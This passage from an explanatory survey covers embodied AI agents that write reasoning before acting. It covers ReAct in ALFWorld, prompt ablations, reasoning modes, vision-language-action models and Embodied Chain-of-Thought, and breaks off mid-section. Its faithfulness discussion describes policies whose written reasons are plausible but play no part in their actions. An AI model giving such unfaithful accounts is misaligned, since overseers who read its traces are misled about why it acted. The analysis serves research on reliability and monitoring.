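# Embodied AI agents that write their reasoning before each action: how they work and whether the reasoning makes them more reliable

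## What it means for an agent to think in writing before it acts

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated world. Examples include a robot arm that clears a table, a self-driving car, and a program that plays a text game about household chores. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a written description of a room, and produces an action. The model that maps observations to actions is called the agent's policy.

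Since about 2022 researchers have been building embodied agents that also write. Before it moves, the agent puts down a sentence or two of ordinary language about what it has found, what it still has to do and what it will try next. This text is the agent's trace, and a single entry in it is a thought. The usual order is think-then-act: the thought comes first, and the policy then produces the action with the thought as part of its input. (Some systems go the other way, decide-then-explain, and write the text once they have produced the action.)

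Writing out its reasoning might improve an agent's actions, because an agent that can refer to a written plan may be less likely to lose track of it. People might also be able to read the reasoning to learn why the robot acted as it did, or even what it is about to do. An experiment can support one of these possible benefits without supporting the other.

### One cycle in a simulated kitchen

The format is easiest to see in a text game. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) showed a large language model a few complete episodes of ALFWorld, a game of household chores, with thoughts that people had written in by hand. The model then played new games in the same style. In one of the example episodes, the task is "put a clean lettuce in diningtable", and the opening observation lists 29 pieces of furniture and equipment, 13 of them cabinets.

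In its first thought, the agent in this episode splits the chore into finding a lettuce, cleaning it at the sink and putting it on the table. In its second, it lists the likely places for a lettuce and picks the fridge to start with. The fridge holds only a cup, an egg and two potatoes, so the agent walks to the dining table, where it goes through one full cycle of observation, thought and action. The game prints an observation listing the table's contents, which include a lettuce. The agent writes "think: Now I find a lettuce (1). Next, I need to take it." The game returns "OK." and nothing in the kitchen changes. The agent then acts by writing "take lettuce 1 from diningtable 1", and the game returns a new observation: "You pick up the lettuce 1 from the diningtable 1." The agent begins the next cycle with a thought about the sink.

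The thought itself changed nothing in the environment. In the blog post that accompanied *ReAct*, Yao and Cao (2022) explain that actions bring feedback from the environment, while thoughts only add to the text the model has to work with. That added text can still matter a good deal, because a language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece can depend on everything before it. A note that the lettuce has been found and needs taking, whether true or false, comes directly before the next command and can influence it.

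Yao and colleagues treated a thought as an extra kind of action and let the model choose when to write one in these games. Later prompts are often stricter. The one in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) requires a line starting with "Thought:" and then one starting with "Action:" on every turn, and the agent must copy the action exactly from a list that the game supplies. The format was still in use in October 2026, when *Verify--Backtrack Loop* (2026) compared it with a version without thinking on the same game. The researchers made that version by deleting the thought lines from the example episode.

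### Commands and movements

A discrete action is one choice from a list, such as "take lettuce 1 from diningtable 1". The ALFWorld prompt in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) has twelve command templates, including "go to", "open", "take", "heat" and "slice", and the agent fills in the objects. If a command is impossible, the game returns a message that nothing happens.

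A real robot arm needs a stream of small motor commands rather than a single "take" command. Most current robot policies produce these in action chunks, which are short runs of commands that follow one look at the scene and, in agents that write, one reasoning trace. A driving policy works similarly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) defines the policy's action as a series of waypoints at fixed time intervals, each giving a distance forward, a distance sideways and a heading relative to the car.

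The difference affects how much of the next action a thought determines. In the kitchen game, "Next, I need to take it" almost fully determines the next command. With "Pass the fallen tree on the left", the policy still has to get from elsewhere how early, how sharply and how fast the car should turn.

Policies that produce such movements are mostly vision-language-action models, or VLAs. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai et al., 2025) defines a VLA as a model that generates actions from visual and linguistic inputs and is built on at least one large vision or language model. This definition includes systems where a language model writes a plan and a separate controller carries it out, but the term more often means a single policy that turns images and an instruction into robot or vehicle movements. Many VLAs produce something between the inputs and the movements, and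 Zhong and colleagues sort these intermediate products into types, including computer code, a predicted picture of the goal and a path through the scene. Written reasoning is another type, though they see it mainly as a way to improve the others.

### The policy as a formula

Foutter and colleagues write a think-then-act policy as a product of two probabilities. In words rather than their symbols:

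p(thought, action | observation) = p(thought | observation) × p(action | thought, observation)

The vertical bar means "given". The factor p(thought | observation) is the probability that the agent writes a particular thought given what it observes. The factor p(action | thought, observation) is the probability that it takes a particular action given the same observation and the thought it has just written. In a text game, "observation" stands for the whole history so far, since the model rereads all of it at every step.

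The observation appears in both factors, so under this formula the policy can choose an action directly from the camera image and ignore the thought.

It is hard to tell from an agent's behavior whether its actions depend on what it writes. In an invented example, a tree has fallen across the road, and a driving policy writes "my lane is blocked" 90% of the time and "my lane is clear" 10% of the time. Suppose it relies on its text, changing lanes 95% of the time after "blocked" and 5% of the time after "clear". Overall it changes lanes with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, which is 86%. A second policy writes the same sentences at the same rates but steers by the camera alone, and changes lanes 86% of the time whatever it has written. The two policies have the same success rate. Across many roads, the second policy's text and steering will also mostly agree, because both come from the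 same image. When there is a tree, it usually writes "blocked" and usually swerves.

An intervention test edits, removes or replaces an agent's reasoning trace while holding its other inputs fixed. This can distinguish a driving policy that relies on its text from one that relies on the camera. If an experimenter changes "blocked" to "clear" in the trace but leaves the image alone, the policy that relies on its text will nearly always stay in its lane, while the camera-driven policy will act as it did before the edit.

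Foutter and colleagues also describe a stricter policy that would have no such bypass. It writes a description of the scene, then a justification, then the name of a manoeuvre. Each stage depends only on the one before it, so the car's path depends only on the named manoeuvre. If someone overwrote "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car would have to turn right, whatever the camera showed. This design seems likely to lose precision, because the name of a manoeuvre cannot convey the width of a gap in centimetres. Engineers therefore have good reason to let the action part of the model keep using the image.

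### Functional and faithful reasoning

The bypass is why two properties of a trace need separate names. Reasoning is functional if it improves the agent's performance. It is faithful if it reflects the process that actually produced the action. The terms are those of Foutter and colleagues, who treat them as independent axes. The fallen tree can fill all four combinations:

| | Faithful | Not faithful |
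|---|---|---|
| **Functional** | The agent writes that a tree blocks the lane and the next lane is free. It changes lanes for that reason, and without the text it would have hit the tree. | The agent writes the same words, but any mention of an obstacle makes this policy swerve left. The swerve avoids the tree. The free lane, which the agent gave as its reason, played no part. |
| **Not functional** | The agent writes that the dark shape is a shadow, drives on because of that, and hits the tree. Without the text it would have braked. | The agent writes about a pedestrian who is not there. The car steers by the camera image, exactly as it would have with no text. |

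When the car mistakes the tree for a shadow and crashes, its trace contains bad reasoning but accurately records why the car acted as it did, which makes it very useful to an engineer investigating the crash. The swerve to the left is a harder case for anyone who checks an agent by reading its traces, because the driving is good and the explanation is plausible but wrong.

There is some evidence that a model's driving can improve even when its text does not. Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo, a family of driving VLAs, on 200 samples. One was trained with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training to reproduce example outputs. The other was then also trained with reinforcement learning, a trial-based method that makes outputs that earn reward more likely. An annotator looked at each image and judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether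 each fitted the scene. The version with reinforcement learning improved most reliably in sideways accuracy when its text was the better one. But it also improved when neither text fitted the scene, and in cases where the annotator preferred the older version's text.

This is a small study, and it bears on faithfulness only indirectly. The annotator compared the text with the picture, which shows whether a description is accurate but not whether the policy used it. As Foutter and colleagues point out, a trace can fit the scene, be coherent and match the manoeuvre even when it didn't produce the action. Still, the comparison shows that better driving is poor evidence of better reasoning.

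### What "more reliable" can mean

The simplest measure of reliability is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent finishes the task. A second measure, robustness, is how much of that success remains when the lighting changes, the camera shifts or an unfamiliar object appears. A third is the number of unsafe actions, such as collisions. Written reasoning can improve one of these measures and leave the others unchanged or make them worse. For example, an agent that stops to write in traffic may choose a better action but take it too late.

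Small improvements per step matter because errors compound over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, the agent completes a 50-step task without error with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%. At 0.98 per step, the figure falls to about 36%. To finish nine tasks in ten, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.8% per step, or roughly one error in 475 steps. Yao and colleagues note that some ALFWorld tasks take even an expert more than 50 steps.

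The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that a single failure ruins the task, and neither is quite true. In the lettuce episode, the agent wasted two moves going to the fridge on a wrong guess, but a dropped glass is harder to recover from. A trace might help the agent both make fewer mistakes and notice mistakes in time to repair them, and a success rate alone does not separate these effects.

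### Where researchers test these agents

ALFWorld is the standard text setting. Its six types of chore are putting an object somewhere, doing so after cleaning, heating or cooling it (three separate types), examining an object under a lamp, and putting two objects somewhere. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) classes it as partially observable, which means the agent learns what is in a cabinet only by going there and opening it if it is closed. Yao and colleagues tested on 134 games their agents had not seen. The games need no vision or motor skill, so they isolate planning and keeping track, but a good result is little evidence of how well a robot can handle objects.

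LIBERO tests a simulated robot arm that works from camera images and a written instruction. Its four usual suites have ten tasks each. LIBERO-Spatial varies the positions of the same objects, LIBERO-Object varies the objects, LIBERO-Goal varies the goal within the same scene, and LIBERO-Long requires several manipulations in a row. Strong policies now complete nearly all of the standard tasks, so a reasoning trace can improve their success rates only slightly.

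LIBERO-Plus takes the LIBERO tasks and varies them in seven ways: the layout of the objects, the camera angle, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, and sensor noise. A policy that has only memorised movements for one familiar setup should do badly on it.

Driving studies mostly use recordings of human drivers. The policy receives the camera images from one moment and predicts a path, and the researchers measure the average distance between its waypoints and the human's, called average displacement error. This test is easy to run and repeat, but it penalises a policy that sensibly chooses to pass an obstacle on the other side from the human. Because the car never drives the predicted path, the researchers also can't see what would have happened next.

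### The field in late 2026

Robot policies have improved quickly in the past few months. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports the share of tasks across five benchmarks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 25% to 43% in three months, after rising from 17% to 25% over the previous year. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every dedicated robot policy.

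*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested how well such models control a whole body. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid through a coding tool. It had five practice episodes per task, then faced ten new scenes with only the notes and code it had written. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and no laundry reached the washing machine. The notes in this test carried lessons from practice into later episodes, so they served a different purpose from a thought written before each action.

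Google DeepMind (2025) presented Gemini Robotics 1.5 as a VLA that "thinks before taking action and shows its process". *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the model's successor in November 2026 as the company's most capable VLA. In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot using the new model picked metal brackets from bulk bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed, with 96% success, according to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026). A separate reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the overall workflow, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, so the success rate is hard to compare with a benchmark score.

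## Prompted agents that treat thoughts as extra actions

ReAct, the method used in the lettuce episode, needs only a prompt with a few worked examples and no training. Many later agents use the same format, and several groups have changed or removed parts of it to find out which parts matter.

### How the method works

In a text game, an agent normally picks its actions from a set A, the commands that the game accepts. Yao and colleagues enlarge this set to A ∪ L, where L is all of language, so on any turn the model can write either a command, such as "open fridge 1", or any other sentence.

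Going into turn t, the model has a context c_t, which is the full record of observations (o) and actions (a) so far:

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

A command and the observation that follows it both join this record. A thought changes nothing in the room, so the new context is simply the old one with the thought added:

c_{t+1} = (c_t, thought)

An agent would have little chance of learning by trial and error which sentences are worth writing, because there are endlessly many. Yao and colleagues therefore used PaLM-540B, a Google language model already trained on a great deal of human text, without training it further. Their prompt contains two complete episodes of the same type of chore, followed by descriptions of the new room and the new task.

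The thoughts in the examples split the goal into parts, mark a part as finished, name the next part, or give a commonsense guess about where an object is. They appear at only a few points, because most moves are routine. An ALFWorld prompt in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) still lets the model decide when to think, as ReAct did. On each turn the model chooses "THOUGHT" or "ACTION", with instructions to think when necessary but to act directly more often.

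### The difference from Inner Monologue

Inner Monologue, which Wenlong Huang and colleagues presented a few months before ReAct, also puts sentences between a robot's actions, by feeding reports from the environment back into the language model that plans the robot's next step. Yao and colleagues argue that this falls short of inner thought, because the text covers only what the agent observes and what it still has to achieve. A ReAct thought can also contain a guess about where people keep lettuce, or a decision to move on to the next stage.

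To test whether the difference matters, they rewrote the thoughts in their own examples. The new thoughts are frequent but are limited to restating the goal and the current subgoal. In the lettuce example, "First I need to find a lettuce" comes before each of four commands in a row. This version imitates Inner Monologue inside a text game, so its score does not measure how well Huang and colleagues' robot system performs.

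### One game in three formats

Yao and colleagues print one test game in full for each format. The task is "put a clean knife in countertop".

The ReAct agent starts by writing two thoughts. The first splits the task into finding, cleaning and placing a knife, and the second lists likely places, starting with cabinet 1. The agent then visits six cabinets and three drawers, without writing any thoughts or opening the ones that are shut, before it finds a knife on the second countertop. After that, it writes a thought each time it moves to a new stage of the task. For instance, after picking up the knife, it notes that it must go to the sink and clean it. It finishes after 16 commands and five thoughts.

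Without thoughts, the agent happens to find the knife in two moves. It then walks to another countertop and tries to clean the knife with a sink on the other side of the room. The game returns "Nothing happens." The agent circles the countertops, trying to pick up the knife it is already holding and to clean it again, but never goes to the sink.

In the Inner Monologue style, the agent's first thought is that it needs "to find and take a clean knife", so its plan omits the cleaning step. The agent puts the dirty knife on the countertop and then keeps repeating the same "put" command. Yao and colleagues suspect that the wording led the model to treat the knife as already clean. If so, the thoughts did influence the agent's actions, but they misled it.

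### The ALFWorld results

For each type of chore, the researchers annotated three episodes. A prompt uses two of them, and order counts, which gives six possible prompts. The action-only prompts use the same episodes with the thoughts deleted. (The action-only cleaning example printed in the paper still contains one thought, apparently by mistake.) All versions played the 134 unseen games, with these success rates in percent:

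| Format | Put | Clean | Heat | Cool | Examine | Put two | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only, best of 6 | 88 | 42 | 74 | 67 | 72 | 41 | 45 |
| ReAct, average | 65 | 39 | 83 | 76 | 55 | 24 | 57 |
| ReAct, best of 6 | 92 | 58 | 96 | 86 | 78 | 41 | 71 |
| Inner Monologue style, average | 55 | 59 | 60 | 55 | 23 | 24 | 48 |
| Inner Monologue style, best of 6 | 62 | 68 | 87 | 57 | 39 | 33 | 53 |

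The usual comparison is ReAct's 71% success rate against 45% for action-only prompting, or about 95 games against 60. Each figure comes from the best of six prompts, chosen by their results on the test games. The averages are a better guide to what someone writing a new prompt could expect. ReAct averaged 57%. The table gives no average for the action-only prompts, but Yao and colleagues report that ReAct's relative gain over the matching action-only prompt averaged 62%, which implies an action-only average of roughly 35%. Even the worst ReAct prompt, at 48%, beat both the best action-only prompt and BUTLER, an agent trained to imitate about 100,000 expert episodes per type of chore, whose best score was 37%.

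In the action-only row, the six chore scores average 64%, but the overall score is 45%, probably because each chore's score comes from the best prompt for that chore, while the overall score comes from the best single prompt across all chores. If so, picking the best examples separately for each chore would shrink ReAct's lead from 26 points to about 11, since its best chore scores average 75%. Thoughts may have helped partly by making the agent less dependent on a lucky choice of examples.

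The Inner Monologue style scored 18 points lower than ReAct with the best prompts and 9 points lower on average. It scored higher than ReAct on the cleaning chores, even though the knife game is one of them.

### Changing the thoughts in the examples

If the model uses its thoughts to reason, the content of those thoughts should matter. Mudit Verma, Siddhant Bhambri and Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University tested this in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. They kept the ALFWorld set-up but edited the worked examples.

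One edit combined all the thoughts into one at the start. Since the agent can't yet know where anything is, "Now I find a spraybottle" became "Once I find a spraybottle". A second version of this edit also replaced the names of objects and places with phrases such as "the object". Another edit replaced every thought with a placebo, a stock prompting phrase that contains nothing about the task. Another reversed the order of the statements within a thought, so that "Next, I need to take the spraybottle" came before the statement that the agent had found one.

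In one edit, the researchers inserted two impossible commands into each example, each followed by "Nothing happens.", and removed the advice about what to do next. In a second version, they added thoughts explaining why the commands had failed.

The remaining edits kept the thoughts unchanged but made the examples less similar to the new task. Some changes were small, such as replacing "cabinet" with "cupboard". In the most extreme version, both examples came from a different type of chore.

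The two GPT-3.5 models played all 134 games. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played 60 each, to save money. Success rates are in percent:

| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard ReAct) | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| Thoughts gathered at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Gathered, without specific names | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
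| Placebo thoughts | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Order within thoughts reversed | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Failed commands | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
| Failed commands with explanations | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| Different goal location, some pointless repeated actions | 30 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
| Shortest possible solutions | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50 | 43.3 |
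| Six examples, one per type of chore | 32 | prompt too long | 23.3 | 50 |
| One of the two examples from another chore | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both examples from another chore | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that models using ReAct mostly copy from examples that closely resemble the new task. In their view, neither interleaving thoughts with actions nor the content of the thoughts explains ReAct's performance.

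### How far the conclusion holds

The last row is very strong evidence that these models needed examples similar to the task. The success rates of all four collapsed when both examples came from another chore, although the chores share most of their commands. In a further test, the examples showed GPT-3.5-Instruct how to put one object somewhere, but the task was to put two. Its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. If the model had learned the plan from the examples, it should have been able to carry it out twice.

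The finding on interleaving is also fairly solid for the GPT models, since all three improved by 17 to 20 points when the thoughts were gathered at the start. Claude's score fell from 56.6% to 50%, a difference of four games. The result is evidence against spreading the thoughts out, but it doesn't show that the agent could do without them, because the gathered examples still contain a complete plan in words.

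The placebo result supports the general claim for only three of the four models. Claude Opus fell from 56.6% to 30%, or from 34 games to 18, which is unlikely to be chance even with a sample of 60. Claude was also the best of the four under the standard prompt. Perhaps the other three models got little out of the useful thoughts, so the placebo had little benefit to remove. After GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote a thought, its next command was invalid 80% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-3.5-Instruct.

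Verma and colleagues have a better argument in the row with failed commands, which is the closest they come to an action-only test. Those examples offer no advice about what to do next, yet no model did much worse than with standard ReAct, and two did far better. But the edit both removed the advice and showed the model what an error looks like and how an episode continues after one. The study has no plain action-only condition, which would have settled the matter.

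The edits also don't fully test the claim about reasoning, because they changed only the examples. The agent still wrote its own text during the game, and the success rates don't show whether it copied the placebo phrase or wrote something useful. To show that a thought the agent has just written doesn't influence its next command, an experiment would have to change that thought.

Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) tried this on a small scale in *ReflAct*. They paused a Llama-3.1-8B agent in a game about heating an apple, just after it had opened the microwave, and gave it either no thought, a relevant thought or one of two misleading ones. The relevant thought concentrated the model's probabilities on suitable commands, and the misleading ones made unsuitable commands more likely. The test covers only one moment in one game, but it is evidence against the idea that the model ignores its thoughts.

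The model also concentrated its probabilities on fewer commands when it wrote thoughts. Averaged over all 134 games, the entropy of its distribution over possible commands was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. If the logarithms are natural, that is like going from an even choice among three or four commands to having nearly decided on one. This doesn't show that the model chose better commands, since it can be just as decided about a wrong one.

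### A comparison with an action-only column

Kim and colleagues also ran the comparison that was missing in 2024. Four models played the 134 games without thoughts, with one plan at the start, with a ReAct thought at each step, and with the researchers' own kind of thought. In this last version, called ReflAct, the prompt tells the agent to "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal". Where a ReAct agent might write that it has found a spray bottle and must take it, a ReflAct agent writes that it is at cabinet 2, has found the bottle and is closer to placing it on the toilet. Success rates are in percent:

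| Model | No thoughts | One plan at the start | ReAct | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 85.8 | 85.1 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 | 59.0 | 53.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6 | 30.6 | 29.1 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.7 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 83.6 |

Every model did better with thoughts than without, and standard ReAct improved results by 7 to 28 points. Writing one plan at the start worked about as well as writing a thought at every step, which agrees with Verma and colleagues' findings on interleaving. The single plan worked less well in ScienceWorld, a text game of school science tasks, where Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 27.5% of tasks with ReAct, 14.7% with a single plan and 14.2% with no thoughts. Kim and colleagues attribute this to weaker models' difficulty in remembering and following the plan.

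The last column suggests that the content of the thoughts matters. ReflAct differs from ReAct in one sentence of instructions and in the wording of the example's thoughts, and it doubled the smallest model's success rate. Listing the agent's state or the goal without relating the two gave no such gain.

Thoughts also caused some failures. Although ReAct gave a net gain, both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B failed some games with it that they solved without thoughts. One agent looking for a soap bar found only a soap bottle in a cabinet, put it back, then wrote a thought that sent it to the same cabinet again, and it ended up in a loop. With ReflAct, neither model failed a game that it had solved both with ReAct and without thoughts.

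One ReflAct episode contains almost the same mistake as the knife game. The agent tries to cool a lettuce with a fridge on the other side of the room, and nothing happens. It then writes that it must be at the fridge to do this, walks over and succeeds.

### How much old reasoning to keep

In the original format, every thought stays in the context until the game ends, so the model rereads more and more of its own text. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues (2025) tested a shorter context in Robotouille, a simulated kitchen where an agent prepares sandwiches, burgers and soup. Their version of ReAct kept only the previous step's reasoning and action, along with the instructions and the worked example. They report that it performed better than the full version and cost less to run.

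With this shortened history, GPT-4o completed 47% of tasks without cooking delays and 11% of those with delays, such as frying or boiling. When it had to write the whole plan in advance, with a thought before each action, it completed 14% and 1%, respectively. The reasoning can't explain the whole gap, because only the ReAct agent saw the results of its actions.

A short memory is probably safer in Robotouille than in most environments, because the agent receives the current state at every step and doesn't need an old note about where the lettuce is. In ALFWorld, an agent that loses its record of where it has looked may search the same cabinet twice.

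*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) separates the effect of writing new reasoning from the effect of keeping old reasoning. It tests state tracking, which means keeping an accurate account of a changing situation. Between 1.4% and 2.3% of Qwen3-8B's decisions were violations when the agent reasoned before each decision, compared with 22.8% when it did not. The rate stayed low even when the researchers deleted each turn's reasoning before the next turn. They estimated that keeping old reasoning had at most 7.6% of the effect of writing new reasoning (a one-sided 95% bound). Old reasoning was more useful when the agent wrote nothing new, and its estimated benefit grew in longer episodes.

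Agents that use software tools seem to gain more from keeping their old reasoning. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping it improves performance by about 2% to 5% in conversations with many tool calls. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes particularly large gains in web research and software engineering. In such work, the old reasoning may hold conclusions that the agent can't recover by looking at its surroundings again.

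### Reasoning switched on and off in newer models

Many models released since these ablations have a built-in reasoning mode, learned through reinforcement learning. In this mode the model writes private text before each action, usually much longer than a ReAct thought. Users can turn the mode off with a setting, so researchers no longer need to delete thoughts from examples to compare an agent with and without reasoning.

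Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Wide, Not Deep*, tested models on 50 ALFWorld games, with three runs of each, and changed only whether reasoning was on. Turning it on raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 56.7% to 71.3% and lowered Qwen3.6-27B's from 82.7% to 77.3%. The gain for GPT-5.4-mini is about 22 episodes out of 150 and is probably real. The loss for Qwen is about eight episodes and could be chance, but Qwen got no visible benefit from writing more than nine times as much text.

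Some mistakes have hardly changed since 2022. Asked to "put a cool tomato in microwave", GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning off put the tomato in without cooling it, much as the earlier agent had skipped cleaning the knife. It then issued the command "look" twenty times in a row and ran out of steps.

Singh and colleagues had a coding agent read the records of 50 training games, all played with reasoning off, and write a page or two of rules. One rule is that a word like "cool" in the task calls for an explicit cooling command. With these rules in the prompt and reasoning still off, GPT-5.4-mini scored 78.7% and Qwen3.6-27B scored 98.0%. Both models scored higher than they had with reasoning on, and wrote far less. GPT-5.4-mini had skipped a step such as cooling in 35.9% of the relevant games, and the rules cut this to 11.5%.

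This suggests that much of the reasoning in ALFWorld goes into repeatedly working out how the game works. It would also help explain why similar examples, which show the right procedure, mattered so much to Verma and colleagues' models. Supplying rules doesn't always solve the problem, though. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues told their agent more about how the kitchen worked, it broke the main rule about half as often but made other mistakes instead. Success on 30 problems rose from 30% to 40%, too small a gain to rule out chance.

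The amount of reasoning can matter as much as whether an agent reasons at all. *Sanzaru* (2026) tests teams of agents in a cooperative game about a bomb, where they choose discrete actions but don't move around a household. With Qwen-3.8-Flash, the success rate over 216 episodes was 20.4% with reasoning off, 30.6% with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or piece of a word), and 59.7% with no limit. The biggest gains came in episodes that required several correct actions while the bomb kept changing.

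With the limited reasoning budget, timeouts fell from 75 to 41. Among the episodes that didn't time out, the share that ended in a wrong action fell from 69% with reasoning off to 62% with limited reasoning, so the choices improved slightly. The number of episodes that ended in a wrong action still rose from 97 to 109, because more of the teams got as far as acting.

All these games describe the world in text. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) instead gave models camera images from a simulated home. The agent chooses a basic movement and its size, such as moving ahead half a metre or rotating 30 degrees. Separate tests cover describing the scene, planning a chore with ready-made navigation commands, walking up to a visible object, and turning the camera until an object is under a crosshair.

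Peng and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 with and without thinking before each action. Thinking improved the models' descriptions and planning but significantly lowered their success at walking up to objects and aiming the camera. The researchers suggest that long reasoning interferes with simple movements.

The paper's main results make that explanation less certain. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before it answers, scored highest of the 15 models on both tasks. It aimed the camera correctly in 64% of cases and reached the object in 63%. The smaller o4-mini, also a reasoning model, scored 45% and 35%. Reasoning evidently doesn't rule out good aim, so the harm in the other two models may come from how they learned to reason, or from how well they turn a judgement such as "slightly to the left" into a number of degrees.

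## Training agents to write reasoning before they act

Prompting suits large models that can already reason. Most robot policies have used much smaller models, which do poorly when they are only prompted to think step by step. Researchers have therefore trained policies to write their reasoning, first with supervised fine-tuning on annotated demonstrations and later with reinforcement learning.

### From seven tokens to 350

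In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) added written reasoning to OpenVLA, an open-source VLA with seven billion parameters. OpenVLA normally turns a camera image and an instruction directly into an action of seven tokens. Each token represents one dimension of the movement, rounded to one of 256 levels, so the language model can produce movements the same way it produces text.

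The new method, Embodied Chain-of-Thought, puts a written trace before those seven tokens and lengthens the output to about 350. The trace always has the same fields. The example below follows one of the model's own traces, except that the coordinates are invented:

| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The instruction in other words | Put the carrot in the red bowl |
| Plan | All the steps | Move to the carrot, grasp it, move to the red bowl, release it |
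| Sub-task | The current step, with a reason | The robot has grasped the carrot, so move to the red bowl |
| Movement | The direction of the next motion, with a reason | The bowl is to the right, so move right |
| Gripper position | Where the robot's hand is in the image | [112, 87] |
| Objects | Names and bounding boxes | red bowl [150, 90, 205, 140] |

The agent writes its reasoning first and the action tokens last. A four-step plan does little to determine how the agent should move in the next fraction of a second, but "move right" narrows the movement considerably.

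### Annotations written in hindsight

Robot datasets contain images, instructions and movements, but not written reasoning. Zawalski and colleagues added reasoning to Bridge V2, a set of 60,000 demonstrations in which people steered a robot arm by remote control. The dataset has more than 2.5 million steps, too many for people to annotate, so they used other models to annotate them, which took seven days.

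A vision-language model first describes the scene. An object detector then takes the description and the instruction and draws a box around each object they mention. For the movement field, a script converts the arm's recorded motion over the next four time steps into one of 729 stock phrases, such as "move left". For the gripper position, vision models locate the gripper in the images, and the researchers use the arm's recorded 3D positions to correct errors. Finally, Google's Gemini 1.0 receives the instruction, the scene description and the movement phrases. It writes the plan, picks the current sub-task at each step and briefly explains the sub-task and the movement.

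Gemini writes its explanations after the fact. Given that the arm moved right, it produces a plausible reason for moving right, which may not be the human operator's reason. A policy trained on these explanations learns to write plausible reasons alongside good movements, but nothing in the training forces the movements to depend on the reasons.

### The gain over OpenVLA

Zawalski and colleagues tested the policies on a real WidowX arm with a single camera, in 314 trials per policy. Some tasks resembled the training data. Others involved spatial relations ("put the mushroom in the left container"), unfamiliar objects or unfamiliar instructions. The researchers ran the tasks from a familiar camera angle and again from a new one. The OpenVLA they compared against had learned from the same Bridge V2 demonstrations, without the annotations. Success rates are in percent:

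| Policy | Familiar view | New view |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 44 | 30 |
| RT-2-X, a closed VLA with 55 billion parameters and more robot data | 47 | 48 |
| OpenVLA with a verbal plan only | 48 | 48 |
| OpenVLA with the full trace | 66 | 64 |

The full trace added 22 points in the familiar view and 34 in the new one, an average of 28. The standard errors are about four points, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

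A purely verbal plan helped much less. Its four-point gain in the familiar view could be chance, though it added 18 points when the camera moved. Zawalski and colleagues argue that a robot has to split a task into steps and also connect each step to what is in front of it. For example, when told to "put the edible object in the bowl" in the familiar view, OpenVLA succeeded 25% of the time with or without a verbal plan, and 88% of the time with the full trace. A plan can repeat "the edible object" without identifying it, but drawing a bounding box requires choosing an object. However, in the same view, the full trace cut success at putting a mushroom in a tall cup from 80% to 30%.

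The experiment doesn't show which of the added fields caused the gain. The movement phrase is a strong candidate, because the script derives it from nearly the same recorded motion as the action. Part of the gain may come from having the policy predict a coarse version of the action before the exact one.

Zawalski and colleagues also added the annotated data to the training mix of a general OpenVLA model trained on 27 robot datasets, where it made up about 13% of the mix. After a quarter as many training steps as their original policy, this one succeeded in 54% of 106 trials from the new camera angle, compared with 69% for the original and 29% for OpenVLA without reasoning. It could also write sensible traces for robots that had no annotations in its training data. In a simulation of one such robot, however, the traces contained more mistakes and success didn't improve.

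### Selecting the reasoning that predicts the action

Embodied Chain-of-Thought fills in every field at every step, even if most of the objects on the table are irrelevant to the task. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (Ganai, Luo and colleagues, Robotics: Science and Systems 2026) presents R&B-EnCoRe, a method for finding out which fields are worth writing.

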